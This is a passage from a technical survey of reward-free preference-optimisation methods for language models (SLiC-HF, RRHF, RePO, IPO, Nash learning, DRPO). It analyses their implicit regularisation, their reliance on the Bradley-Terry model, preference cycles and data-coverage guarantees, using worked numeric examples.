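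If the target texts are samples from the reference policy, the supervised loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant. RLHF's penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which reverses the two policies. The order hardly matters for small changes. Moving the running example's policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) gives a divergence of about 0.006 in either direction. This could explain why models that stay close to the reference policy get similar results with either penalty. For large changes, the two penalties differ greatly. Suppose there is also a nonsense response D, to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million.

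| Policy | RLHF's penalty | Supervised term, minus its constant |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 1.20 | infinite |
| Answers D half the time, otherwise as the reference | 6.2 | 0.69 |

The supervised term penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy would produce. RLHF's penalty instead applies when the policy produces responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, and it grows as those responses become less likely. The supervised term in the second row would stay at 0.69 even if D were a trillion times less likely under the reference policy. It limits the total probability of nonsense only if training keeps the term small.

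The weight $\lambda$ on the supervised term also behaves differently from RLHF's $\beta$. In RLHF, every change in $\beta$ shifts the optimum smoothly. If the data contain the three pairs of the running example equally often and the target texts come from the reference policy, the full SLiC-HF loss has the same best policy, (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), until $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.3. This is because the slope of the hinge loss changes abruptly at the margin. At $\lambda = 1$ the best policy is (0.42, 0.42, 0.16), a tie between A and B, although 73% of people prefer B.

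The experiments don't support a close analogy between the fine-tuning term and RLHF's penalty. In the direct variant, the term used human-written summaries averaging 27 words, yet the model's own summaries kept getting longer. When the targets are instead the model's best-ranked samples, the term itself trains the model towards higher-ranked outputs. Fine-tuning on such samples without any ranking loss raised the share of the model's summaries that the ranking model preferred to human-written ones from 45.0% to 65.4%. A proof for a related loss shows that a fine-tuning term can still limit over-optimisation, even though it isn't equivalent to RLHF's penalty.

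### Does sampling before training remove the need for one?

Yuan and colleagues argued instead that the KL term "degenerates" in RRHF because RRHF can collect all its responses before training, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing.

This is right in one sense. PPO subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sample. If the sample comes from the initial model before any training, the two policies are identical and this term is zero. Training on a fixed set of responses also prevents the model from generating new text that the reward model scores too highly and then learning to write more of it.

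The KL penalty limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy, whereas collecting responses before training does not do this by itself. RRHF's ranking term depends only on the order in which the model ranks the stored responses. A model could keep that order correct while making all of them extremely improbable and writing nonsense instead, and its ranking loss would still be zero. The supervised term prevents this.

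Suppose that RRHF draws two responses at a time from the running example's reference policy, that they have equal lengths, and that the true reward ranks them. With unlimited data, the supervised term is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of the better response in each draw, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.51 and 0.04. These are in the same order as the rewards, so the ranking term is zero and this policy minimises the full loss. It scores 1.31 on the RLHF objective, slightly better than the policy that minimises SLiC's ranking term.

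RRHF therefore does depend on a reference policy, through the sampled responses rather than the formula. A response can be the best of $k$ draws only if it is among them, so its probability under best-of-$k$ sampling is at most $k$ times its reference probability. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most $\log k$, or 1.39 for four samples. The number of samples controls how far the policy can move from the reference, roughly as $\beta$ does in RLHF. With six draws, B's probability rises to 0.88.

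This is the best theoretical case for RRHF without a KL term, and it supports Yuan and colleagues' description of the method as learning from best-of-$n$ sampling. It has several conditions, though:

- All the responses must come from the initial model. In the main experiments, two of the six came from the data set.
- The best-of-$k$ distribution must put the responses in the right order. If the best response is rare, it may not, and the ranking term then pulls the policy away from it.
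- There must be many draws for each prompt. With only one set of responses per prompt, an unrestricted model minimises the loss by always repeating the best response in the set.

The ranking term also did more in practice than this calculation suggests. Alpaca, the instruction-tuned model used in most of the experiments, began with an average reward of −1.18. Training with the supervised term alone raised this to −1.14, and the full loss raised it to −1.03.

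Early sampling did not always keep the model's text ordinary either. Starting from LLaMA, a model without instruction tuning, RRHF raised perplexity from 20.8 to 67.1 with samples from diverse beam search, but lowered it to 17.0 with standard beam search. The 67.1 exceeds the 63.8 from the run in which fresh sampling produced strings of thanks. PPO also raised LLaMA's perplexity, to 42.5, so the starting model was part of the problem.

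### RePO, a close relative of RRHF

Without the supervised term, RRHF's hinge loss needs a margin, since a tie would otherwise satisfy it. The method RePO has this form. Wu and colleagues present it as a simplification of SimPO and SLiC-HF, but the formula is nearer to RRHF's:

$$L = \max(0,\; \delta - p_w + p_l),$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are RRHF's scores for the preferred response and the other one.

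| | SLiC-HF | RRHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Total log-probability | Average per token | Average per token |
| Margin | 1 | 0 | Tuned between 0 and 1 |
| Supervised term | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference policy | No | No | No |

On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RePO won 51.1% of comparisons and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model won 66.6%, about the same as with SimPO. The results improved as the margin grew, then worsened. This is some evidence that RRHF's zero margin was a poor choice, at least for a loss without a supervised term.

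There is less theory behind it. Wu and colleagues prove that SimPO's gradient becomes RePO's as SimPO's scale parameter $\beta$ goes to infinity. As printed, SimPO's gradient also contains a factor of $\beta$, so it grows without limit, and the result holds only after dividing by $\beta$. They reasonably regard this as harmless, because common optimisers largely ignore the overall scale of gradients.

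They also describe the loss as the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. This holds only if the score gap stays above $\delta - 1$. If the gap can take any value, the envelope is zero everywhere, because a convex function that never exceeds 1 must be constant. Neither result identifies the policy that training produces.

RePO's loss, like SLiC's hinge loss, requires the same score gap on a single pair however large the majority that prefers one response. For two 20-token responses and $\delta = 0.5$, the preferred response must become 22,000 times as probable as the other.

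### Treating preferences as evidence about a target policy

A target proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$ looks odd from RLHF's point of view. It has a more natural interpretation if the aim is to reproduce people's choices. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) defines a model's own preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ as the probability that it writes $y_1$, given that it writes one of the two. Raising the probabilities to a power $\gamma$ gives the loss

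$$L = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^\gamma}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^\gamma + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\gamma}\right].$$

This is DPO's loss without the reference policy, apart from the factor $1/\gamma$. Its theorem states that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, every pair of responses appears in the data and the policy can be any distribution, then the unique minimum is the policy proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$. Gradient descent on the probabilities cannot get stuck anywhere else. In the running example with $\gamma = 1$, the policy is again (0.24, 0.67, 0.09). Between A and B, it chooses B 73% of the time, as people do, while RLHF's optimum chooses B 62% of the time.

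A policy can match every pairwise choice and still write mostly nonsense. If people prefer a sensible response to a nonsensical one 99.99% of the time, but there are a million nonsensical responses for each sensible one, the matching policy writes nonsense about 99% of the time. The method therefore adds a KL penalty over everything the model writes, estimated from text the model generates at intervals during training. With this penalty, the theorem no longer describes the minimum, and training again requires sampling.

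*Beyond RLHF* (2025) turns the same idea into a statistical framework. It assumes that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and that people's preferences reveal its probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^\gamma + \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)^\gamma}.$$

Proofs of convergence to RLHF's optimum assume that the RLHF objective is the right goal. With unlimited data, a fixed $\beta$ still ties the policy to the reference policy, while letting $\beta$ shrink to zero produces a policy that always gives the same answer. The proposed correction adds an entropy bonus to the RLHF objective. Without the KL penalty, the corrected objective is the one from which Mao and colleagues derived SLiC, and its optimum is the ideal model.

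The framework also yields a guarantee for a loss without a reference policy. Let $\hat\pi$ minimise the logistic loss on $\gamma\log(\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi(y_l \mid x))$ over $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\epsilon)}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, which must be finite and include $\pi^*$. The constant $C$ measures coverage and is large if the data contain little information about responses that $\pi^*$ would generate. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the bound. This partly answers the original complaint, because it shows that a loss on raw log-probabilities can have a definite target and a known rate of convergence. The result does not cover SLiC or RRHF, because their hinge losses don't recover the preference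 probabilities the argument depends on.

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits another constant, which depends on $R$, the furthest that any policy under consideration can put a response's log-probability from the average for that prompt. According to the paper's conclusion, the dependence is exponential. Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of 100-token and 300-token responses, each with a log-probability of −1 per token. The average is −200, so $R$ is at least 100. If the constant grows like $e^R$, it exceeds $10^{43}$, and no realistic number of comparisons makes the bound informative.

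The assumption about preferences can also imply a strong preference for shorter answers, although labellers often prefer longer ones. If the ideal model gives 10-token and 20-token answers the same probability per token, the formula with $\gamma = 1$ implies that people prefer the shorter one 99.995% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the figure is a more believable 73%, but for answers of 100 and 300 tokens it is again almost 100%.

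In encouraging experiments on TL;DR summaries, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with the logistic loss beat human-written summaries 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was less than half of DPO's. But those runs included a KL penalty on freshly generated text, which the theorem omits, so they tested a slightly different objective. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as RRHF does, would greatly reduce $R$, but the theorem applies only to the total log-probability.

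## When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO make the same error on the same comparisons, provided that a best fit exists. This failure is therefore not a reason to prefer RLHF to DPO, though it could be a reason to prefer losses that don't assume the model, such as SLiC's.

### What the model rules out

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. A third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of each comparison is a difference in rewards, so the three log-odds must sum to zero around the cycle.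 Here each is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and they sum to 2.08.

Changing the formula that turns rewards into probabilities wouldn't help if the majority's preferences form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, a reward function can order every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no such cycle.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose that 51% of people prefer X to Y, 90% prefer Y to Z, and 51% prefer X to Z. Given the first two percentages, the model would require about 90% to prefer X to Z. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model ranks the responses by their average win rate, which is 51% for X and about 70% for Y. RLHF and DPO would both give Y the highest reward, although a majority prefers X to each of the others.

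It is hard to say how often cycles occur. In a simulation with three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

This theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it looks. It assumes that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, so the chance that a random person prefers one response to another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The cycles appear in the majority votes of a small panel, and if the responses' weights differ, they would disappear with enough labellers. The theorem therefore shows that the majority votes of a few people can form a cycle even when the Bradley-Terry model is true.

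Preference cycles may be a bigger problem when a language model is the judge. According to *Back to Blackwell* (2026), models that rank several options often prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Many RL-free pipelines, including SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant, use a model to label their preference pairs.

### From a general objective to IPO

Azar and colleagues avoided rewards by writing the objective in terms of preference probabilities. They call it $\Psi$PO:

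$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\Big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the data, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in RLHF. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much a higher chance of being preferred is worth.

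The first term is an expected reward, where a response $y$ has reward $g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))]$. The formula for the optimal policy therefore applies, and $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\tau}$.

RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives $r(y)$ minus a constant, which has no effect on the optimal policy. But log-odds are a strange measure of success, because raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and a certain win has infinite value.

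Azar and colleagues therefore proposed the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$, which gives IPO. The reward of a response is then its probability of being preferred to a response from $\mu$, written $p(y \succ \mu)$. RL could maximise this reward, but they derived a supervised loss in three steps.

First, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the log-ratio margin that the optimal policy must have on every pair:

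$$\rho^*(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}.$$

A squared loss on the difference between $\rho_\theta$ and this target has its minimum at $\pi^*$. The minimum is unique if $\mu$ and the reference policy can produce the same responses.

The win rates in the target are unknown, so the second step replaces their difference with a recorded label $I$, which is 1 if the labeller preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. For any particular pair this is the wrong target, because the average of $I$ is $p(y \succ y')$ rather than the difference in win rates. The errors cancel over the whole data set because the two responses are independent draws from the same policy and $\rho_\theta$ is the difference of two terms, one for each response.

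Finally, each comparison counts twice, once in each order. The preferred response comes first in one copy, with target $1/\tau$, and second in the other, with target 0. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant,

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\rho_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

This is the squared loss from the GPO family with $\beta = 2\tau$. $\tau$ is not comparable to RLHF's $\beta$, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, with responses from the reference policy, IPO with $\tau = 1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, while DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

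IPO has a definite target whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, but it still reduces each response to one number, its chance of beating a response drawn from $\mu$. With unlimited pairs drawn independently from $\mu$, DPO's best fit, if it exists, orders responses by the same number. Relative to the reference policy, the two methods then favour responses in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them.

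One of Azar and colleagues' tests seems to contradict this. The fourth of its four possible responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but wins only 25% of its other comparisons. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. They attribute DPO's result to the 99% win rate. But the first response's average win rate is only about 50%, so with evenly spread comparisons, DPO's best fit would also favour the fourth. The reported difference probably comes from how they sampled the comparisons or trained the policy.

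### When one response always wins

The case for IPO is much stronger when labellers are unanimous. If A always beats B, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss, and in the limit B has probability zero. This is true for every $\beta$, so the parameter that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference does not affect this limit.

IPO stops at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$. If A and B are the only responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, A's probability rises to 0.993. With $\tau = 1$ it rises only to 0.62, and with a very large $\tau$ it stays close to 0.5.

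Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples of labels are often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A to B and three people chosen at random compare the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct DPO margin for an 80% majority is 13.9, but three unanimous labels push it towards infinity. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's margin would be 5 for these labels, compared with 3 if the pair had unlimited labels.

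Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with small policies that had one adjustable number per response. In one test, the data compared each pair of three responses once, and response A won both of its comparisons. DPO converged to always answering A at every $\tau$ they tried. In a larger test, people were indifferent among 1,000 responses, so the correct policy was uniform. After training on 1,000 random comparisons, DPO gave some unlucky responses probabilities as low as $e^{-57}$. Raising $\tau$ brought IPO close to the uniform policy but hardly helped DPO.

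These experiments confirm the calculation, but they didn't involve language models. A language model shares its weights across all prompts and usually trains for far fewer passes over the data, so training may stop long before any probability gets near zero.

### Does a reward model protect RLHF?

In principle, unanimous labels require infinite reward gaps in RLHF too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF often avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the RL stage still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

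This is plausible. SLiC-HF's reward model, for example, ordered only about 71% of held-out pairs correctly, so most of its predictions were far from certain. But the protection comes from imperfect training, not from RLHF's objective. Azar and colleagues also offered no experiment comparing regularised and unregularised reward models.

Underfitting has to be severe to help much, because the RL stage divides the reward gap by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a modest gap of 2 becomes a log-ratio margin of 20, which multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio of A to B by about 500 million. IPO's margin of 5 multiplies that ratio by only 148.

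Developers can also regularise DPO without a reward model, by stopping training early or by assuming that each label has a fixed probability of being wrong. If that probability is 10%, a unanimous pair is treated as a 90% majority, and the best value of $\beta\rho$ is 2.2. The argument from underfitting therefore supports regularising DPO, but it gives little reason to think that RLHF has better foundations.

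### Does SLiC escape the problem?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) write in *Cal-DPO* that SLiC and IPO have a potential advantage over DPO because they do not need the Bradley-Terry model and can work with general preference probabilities.

For a single pair this is correct, since the hinge loss recovers the majority's order and doesn't diverge when labellers are unanimous.

With more than two responses, the advantage mostly disappears. SLiC scores each response by its log-probability, and RRHF by its average log-probability per token. Both methods therefore put all the responses in a single order, so the theorem about cycles applies to them as it does to a reward model.

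In the Condorcet example, SLiC's ranking loss doesn't favour a particular order. If the three pairs appear equally often, any policy minimises the loss as long as no two of its log-probabilities differ by more than the margin. The running example's reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), meets this condition with SLiC-HF's margin of 1, so the ranking term would on average leave it unchanged. DPO's best policy on the same data is also the reference policy.

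Neither SLiC nor DPO recovers the majority order in the example without a cycle, where 51% prefer X to both alternatives, but SLiC does a little better. Its hinge loss gives X and Y the same score, whereas DPO gives Y the higher implicit reward.

SLiC-HF's knockout tournaments hide cycles in preferences without resolving them. A response that loses drops out, so the matches can't form a cycle and the stored pairs always look consistent. But the order of the responses may depend on the draw. If three responses beat one another in a circle, whichever one sits out the first match wins the tournament.

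On real data, avoiding the Bradley-Terry assumption has brought no obvious benefit. Xiao and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with those of the fine-tuned model and with the preferred responses in the data. On TL;DR summaries, the average win rates were 64.4% for DPO, 64.3% for IPO and 62.2% for SLiC. On Anthropic's dialogues, they were 64.3% for DPO, 59.2% for IPO and 61.6% for SLiC. Differences in tuning could easily explain these gaps, but nothing in the results suggests that the Bradley-Terry assumption limited DPO.

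### Policies that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, saw SLiC as close to optimising preferences directly, though "without convergence guarantees". They proposed to give up single scores altogether. Their preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. The goal is a policy that people prefer at least half the time to the output of any other policy:

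$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\; p(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. In the Condorcet example, both policies give each response a probability of one third at equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. A policy that always answered A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always answered C.

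Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium always gives the same answer if and only if one response beats every other by majority. In the example with X, Y and Z, that answer is X. A reward model scores Y highest because Y is so much better than Z, but this hardly matters if no good policy would write Z. But 51% is a very slim majority, and someone who cares about the size of the majorities could reasonably choose Y.

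Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable. When three groups of people have circular preferences, a small change in the size of the groups can change which response has the highest reward. A policy that only maximises reward then switches completely to that response, whereas the equilibrium changes gradually. This argument is weaker against RLHF with a KL penalty, because a tiny change in reward then barely moves the policy.

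The equilibrium appears to require RL, but Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that a version of IPO can reach it. They draw each pair of responses from the current policy instead of a fixed data set, and a trained preference model labels it. The loss itself is unchanged. Since $\mu$ is now the policy being trained, training can stop only at a policy that satisfies

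$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

Such a policy is the best response to itself, so it is the Nash equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty for each player. Calandriello and colleagues also proved that online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play, in which a policy learns by competing against a copy of itself.

When preferences are circular, the learned policy depends heavily on where the responses come from. Suppose that the stored responses in the Condorcet example come from the reference policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C then has the highest win rate, 53%, because it beats A and half of the responses are A. With a very small $\tau$, a policy trained with ordinary IPO would nearly always answer C, which loses to B two-thirds of the time. In the online version, a shift towards C puts more of C into the new data,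 so B wins more often and the policy moves back.

Online IPO gives an RL-free loss a clear goal that doesn't depend on Bradley-Terry, but it loses much of what made such losses attractive, because developers have to train a preference model and generate new text throughout training. The result also doesn't extend to every loss. For two responses, Calandriello and colleagues showed that online DPO does not share online IPO's equilibrium unless people are indifferent between them. If Bradley-Terry does hold, online DPO training can stop at the RLHF optimum. They asked the same question about SLiC but analysed only DPO.

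### Tolerating a wrong preference model

A preference model with two inputs can represent more than a reward model, but it can still be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, designed a method to limit the effect of such errors. Like IPO, it aims for a high probability that people prefer the policy's responses to those of the policy that generated the data, which the paper calls the reference policy. The reference policy may be unknown, because the responses in a public data set can come from several models.

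There are two simple ways to estimate this probability for a new policy $\pi$. One is to sample responses from $\pi$ and average the preference model's predictions, which gives a wrong answer if the preference model is wrong. The other is to reweight the recorded labels by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that responses more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ count for more. Reweighting fails if the estimate of the reference policy is wrong.

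Xu and colleagues combine a preference model with reweighting. They start from the model's predictions and add a correction, which is the reweighted difference between each recorded label and the model's prediction for that pair. These differences average to zero if the preference model is right, whatever the weights, and the correction removes the model's error if the weights are right. With unlimited data, the estimate is therefore correct if either component is correct, a property called double robustness.

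Their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), chooses the policy with the highest estimate minus a KL penalty. Without assuming Bradley-Terry, they proved that its preference probability falls short of the best available policy's by at most the order of

$$\beta + \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \frac{v}{n} + \left\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right\| \cdot \left\|\hat g - g^*\right\|,$$

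where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $v$ measures the complexity of the class of policies, and $\hat g$ and $g^*$ are the estimated and true preference functions. The last term is a product of two errors, so it vanishes if either is zero and is small if both are fairly small. When Bradley-Terry holds, their corresponding bounds for PPO and DPO contain the reward error and the reference-policy error respectively, without multiplying either by a second error. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that PPO or DPO actually does worse.

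The theorem also requires $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to stay below some constant for every policy it considers. For long texts that constant can be very large. A policy that makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely has a ratio of about 14,000. Xu and colleagues therefore cap the ratios in practice, which reintroduces some of the bias that the correction was meant to remove. DRPO also samples from the policy during training, so it needs more compute than a loss on stored pairs.

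They tested the estimate itself on film reviews, where they knew the reference policy and the true preferences. The correct value was 0.681. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers and used the wrong reference policy, the error was large and hardly fell after 800 comparisons. Correcting either one reduced the error substantially, as the theory predicts.

Language model training experiments have used both Bradley-Terry and the general preference model, which *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The general preference model represents each response as a vector and gives each pair a score that changes sign when the responses swap places. In its simplest form, the vectors are points on a circle and a response beats those less than half a turn behind it, so three evenly spaced responses form a cycle of preferences.

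On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. On Anthropic's dialogues, the general-preference version did best, while the Bradley-Terry version won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. This pattern is consistent with a failure of Bradley-Terry, but it may reflect mislabelled pairs rather than circular preferences, since Xu and colleagues chose the data set for the noisy labels that earlier work had found in it. On general instructions outside the training data, DRPO only matched variants of DPO designed for noisy labels.

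DRPO's most lopsided win was against IPO, which lost 98.5% of their comparisons on TL;DR. The two methods have the same objective, so this result can't show that the objective is wrong. IPO matched DPO on the same task in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, so the settings used for IPO may explain much of the gap.

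## Data coverage and finite-sample guarantees

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum assumes unlimited comparisons. Real data sets are finite and leave out nearly all possible responses. A finite-sample guarantee bounds the quality of a trained policy, given the number of comparisons and the responses they cover. Theorists proved such guarantees for RLHF before they turned to RL-free losses, but mostly for algorithms that developers don't use.

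### Error bounds and pessimism in RLHF

The oldest results concern duelling bandits. A learner's regret is its total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites lower bounds for standard bandit and RL problems under which worst-case regret over $T$ rounds must grow like $\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per round still goes to zero, but halving it takes four times as many rounds.

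RLHF developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons they already have, rather than choosing what to compare next as a duelling bandit does. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed this offline setting. They assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the fitted weights shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ when measured on the reward differences between the compared responses. They also showed that splitting a ranking of several responses into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, still leads to the correct reward, though a loss on whole rankings uses the data more efficiently.

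The bound has a large constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because comparisons that one response almost always wins reveal little about the size of the reward gap $g$. The information in one label is $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)$, which is 0.25 when the gap is 0, 0.105 when it is 2, and about 0.00005 when it is 10.

A reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one response appears in a single comparison and wins by luck. The error in its fitted reward hardly affects the average error, but that reward is high, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward will choose the response. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that this policy can fail, and that a pessimistic one does better if the data cover a good policy. The pessimistic method judges each policy by the least favourable reward function consistent with the data. It gives the lucky response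 little credit, because the response's true reward could easily be low.

Zhan and colleagues went beyond linear rewards in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their algorithm learns a policy about as good as any target policy that the data cover. This requirement, called partial coverage, means the data don't have to include bad responses as thoroughly as good ones.

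### How far PPO is from the algorithms in the proofs

Standard RLHF fits one reward model and trains the policy on its scores, without considering other plausible rewards or how little data supports a particular score. The KL penalty discourages responses that are improbable under the reference policy, but its strength does not depend on the number of comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that the earlier pessimistic algorithms contain steps that are intractable for language models, such as searching over a confidence region of reward functions.

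PPO adds a second gap. According to Wu, Yang and colleagues, theoretical work on PPO and similar methods still assumes that the learner observes numerical rewards and has no KL penalty. Proofs for RLHF generally assume that the RL stage finds the best policy for its reward. This can be a poor approximation, since Ziegler and colleagues' runs were well short of the optimum after two million continuations.

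RLHF in 2023 therefore had finite-sample theory that SLiC and RRHF lacked, but that theory covered the problem RLHF is meant to solve and gave no guarantee for the policy a PPO run produces.

### What stored comparisons leave undetermined

If labellers compare only A and B in the running example, the RLHF optimum and the earlier policy that answers C 90% of the time have the same DPO loss. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are about 0.21 and 1.16 respectively, so the $\beta$ in DPO's loss does not control the KL divergence here.

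RLHF's reward model is also trained without any judgements of C. But the RL stage samples from the policy and computes the KL penalty on those samples, so a policy that often answers C is penalised for it. If the reward model assigns C a reward of 1.5, halfway between the rewards for A and B, the optimal policy for these rewards is (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). This policy scores 1.20 on the true objective, compared with 1.33 for the optimum and −1.0 for the bad policy above. RL would produce the bad policy only if the reward model gave C a reward of about 5.1.

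Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. They proved that DPO and similar offline methods need global coverage to be sure of approaching the optimal policy. This means that some constant $C$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every response and every policy, where the reference policy also generates the data. A policy that always gives the response $y$ has a ratio of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every response needs a reference probability of at least $1/C$. In the running example, $C = 5$ is enough. For Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations, $C$ would have to exceed $10^{112}$.

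RLHF with sampling needs the ratio to stay below a constant only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy, because the KL penalty rules out the others. It also needs a reward model that is accurate on average over the data. Song and colleagues suggested a hybrid method that keeps DPO's loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. This method recovers most of the benefit without a separate reward model.

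The local condition is weaker but still demanding. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of one in a million can have a KL divergence of only about 0.08 from the reference policy, even though its probability ratio for that response is 10,000. A policy with a small KL divergence can therefore still exploit rare responses on which the reward model has little or no data.

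### The regularisation that offline losses do provide

DPO's loss does hold the policy near the reference policy to some extent, and Tang and colleagues worked out how. Near the start of training, every margin $\rho_\theta$ is small, so any smooth loss in their family is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta] + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta^2].$$

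Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the second term raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the others. The last term penalises large margins in either direction, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

Apart from a constant factor, the gradient of the KL divergence equals the average gradient of $\rho_\theta^2$ when both responses are fresh samples from the current policy. The offline penalty averages over stored responses. If only A and B are in the data, the policy (0.006, 0.004, 0.99) keeps their probability ratio close to the reference ratio, so its offline penalty is close to zero, although its KL divergence is about 1.5.

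Tang and colleagues gave a counterexample with full data coverage. The reference policy and the data distribution are both mixtures of three bell curves, and the trained policy can only shift the reference policy left or right. The KL divergence and the offline penalty are both zero when there is no shift. But the offline penalty has other local minima far from that point, so gradient descent on it can stop while the KL divergence is still large.

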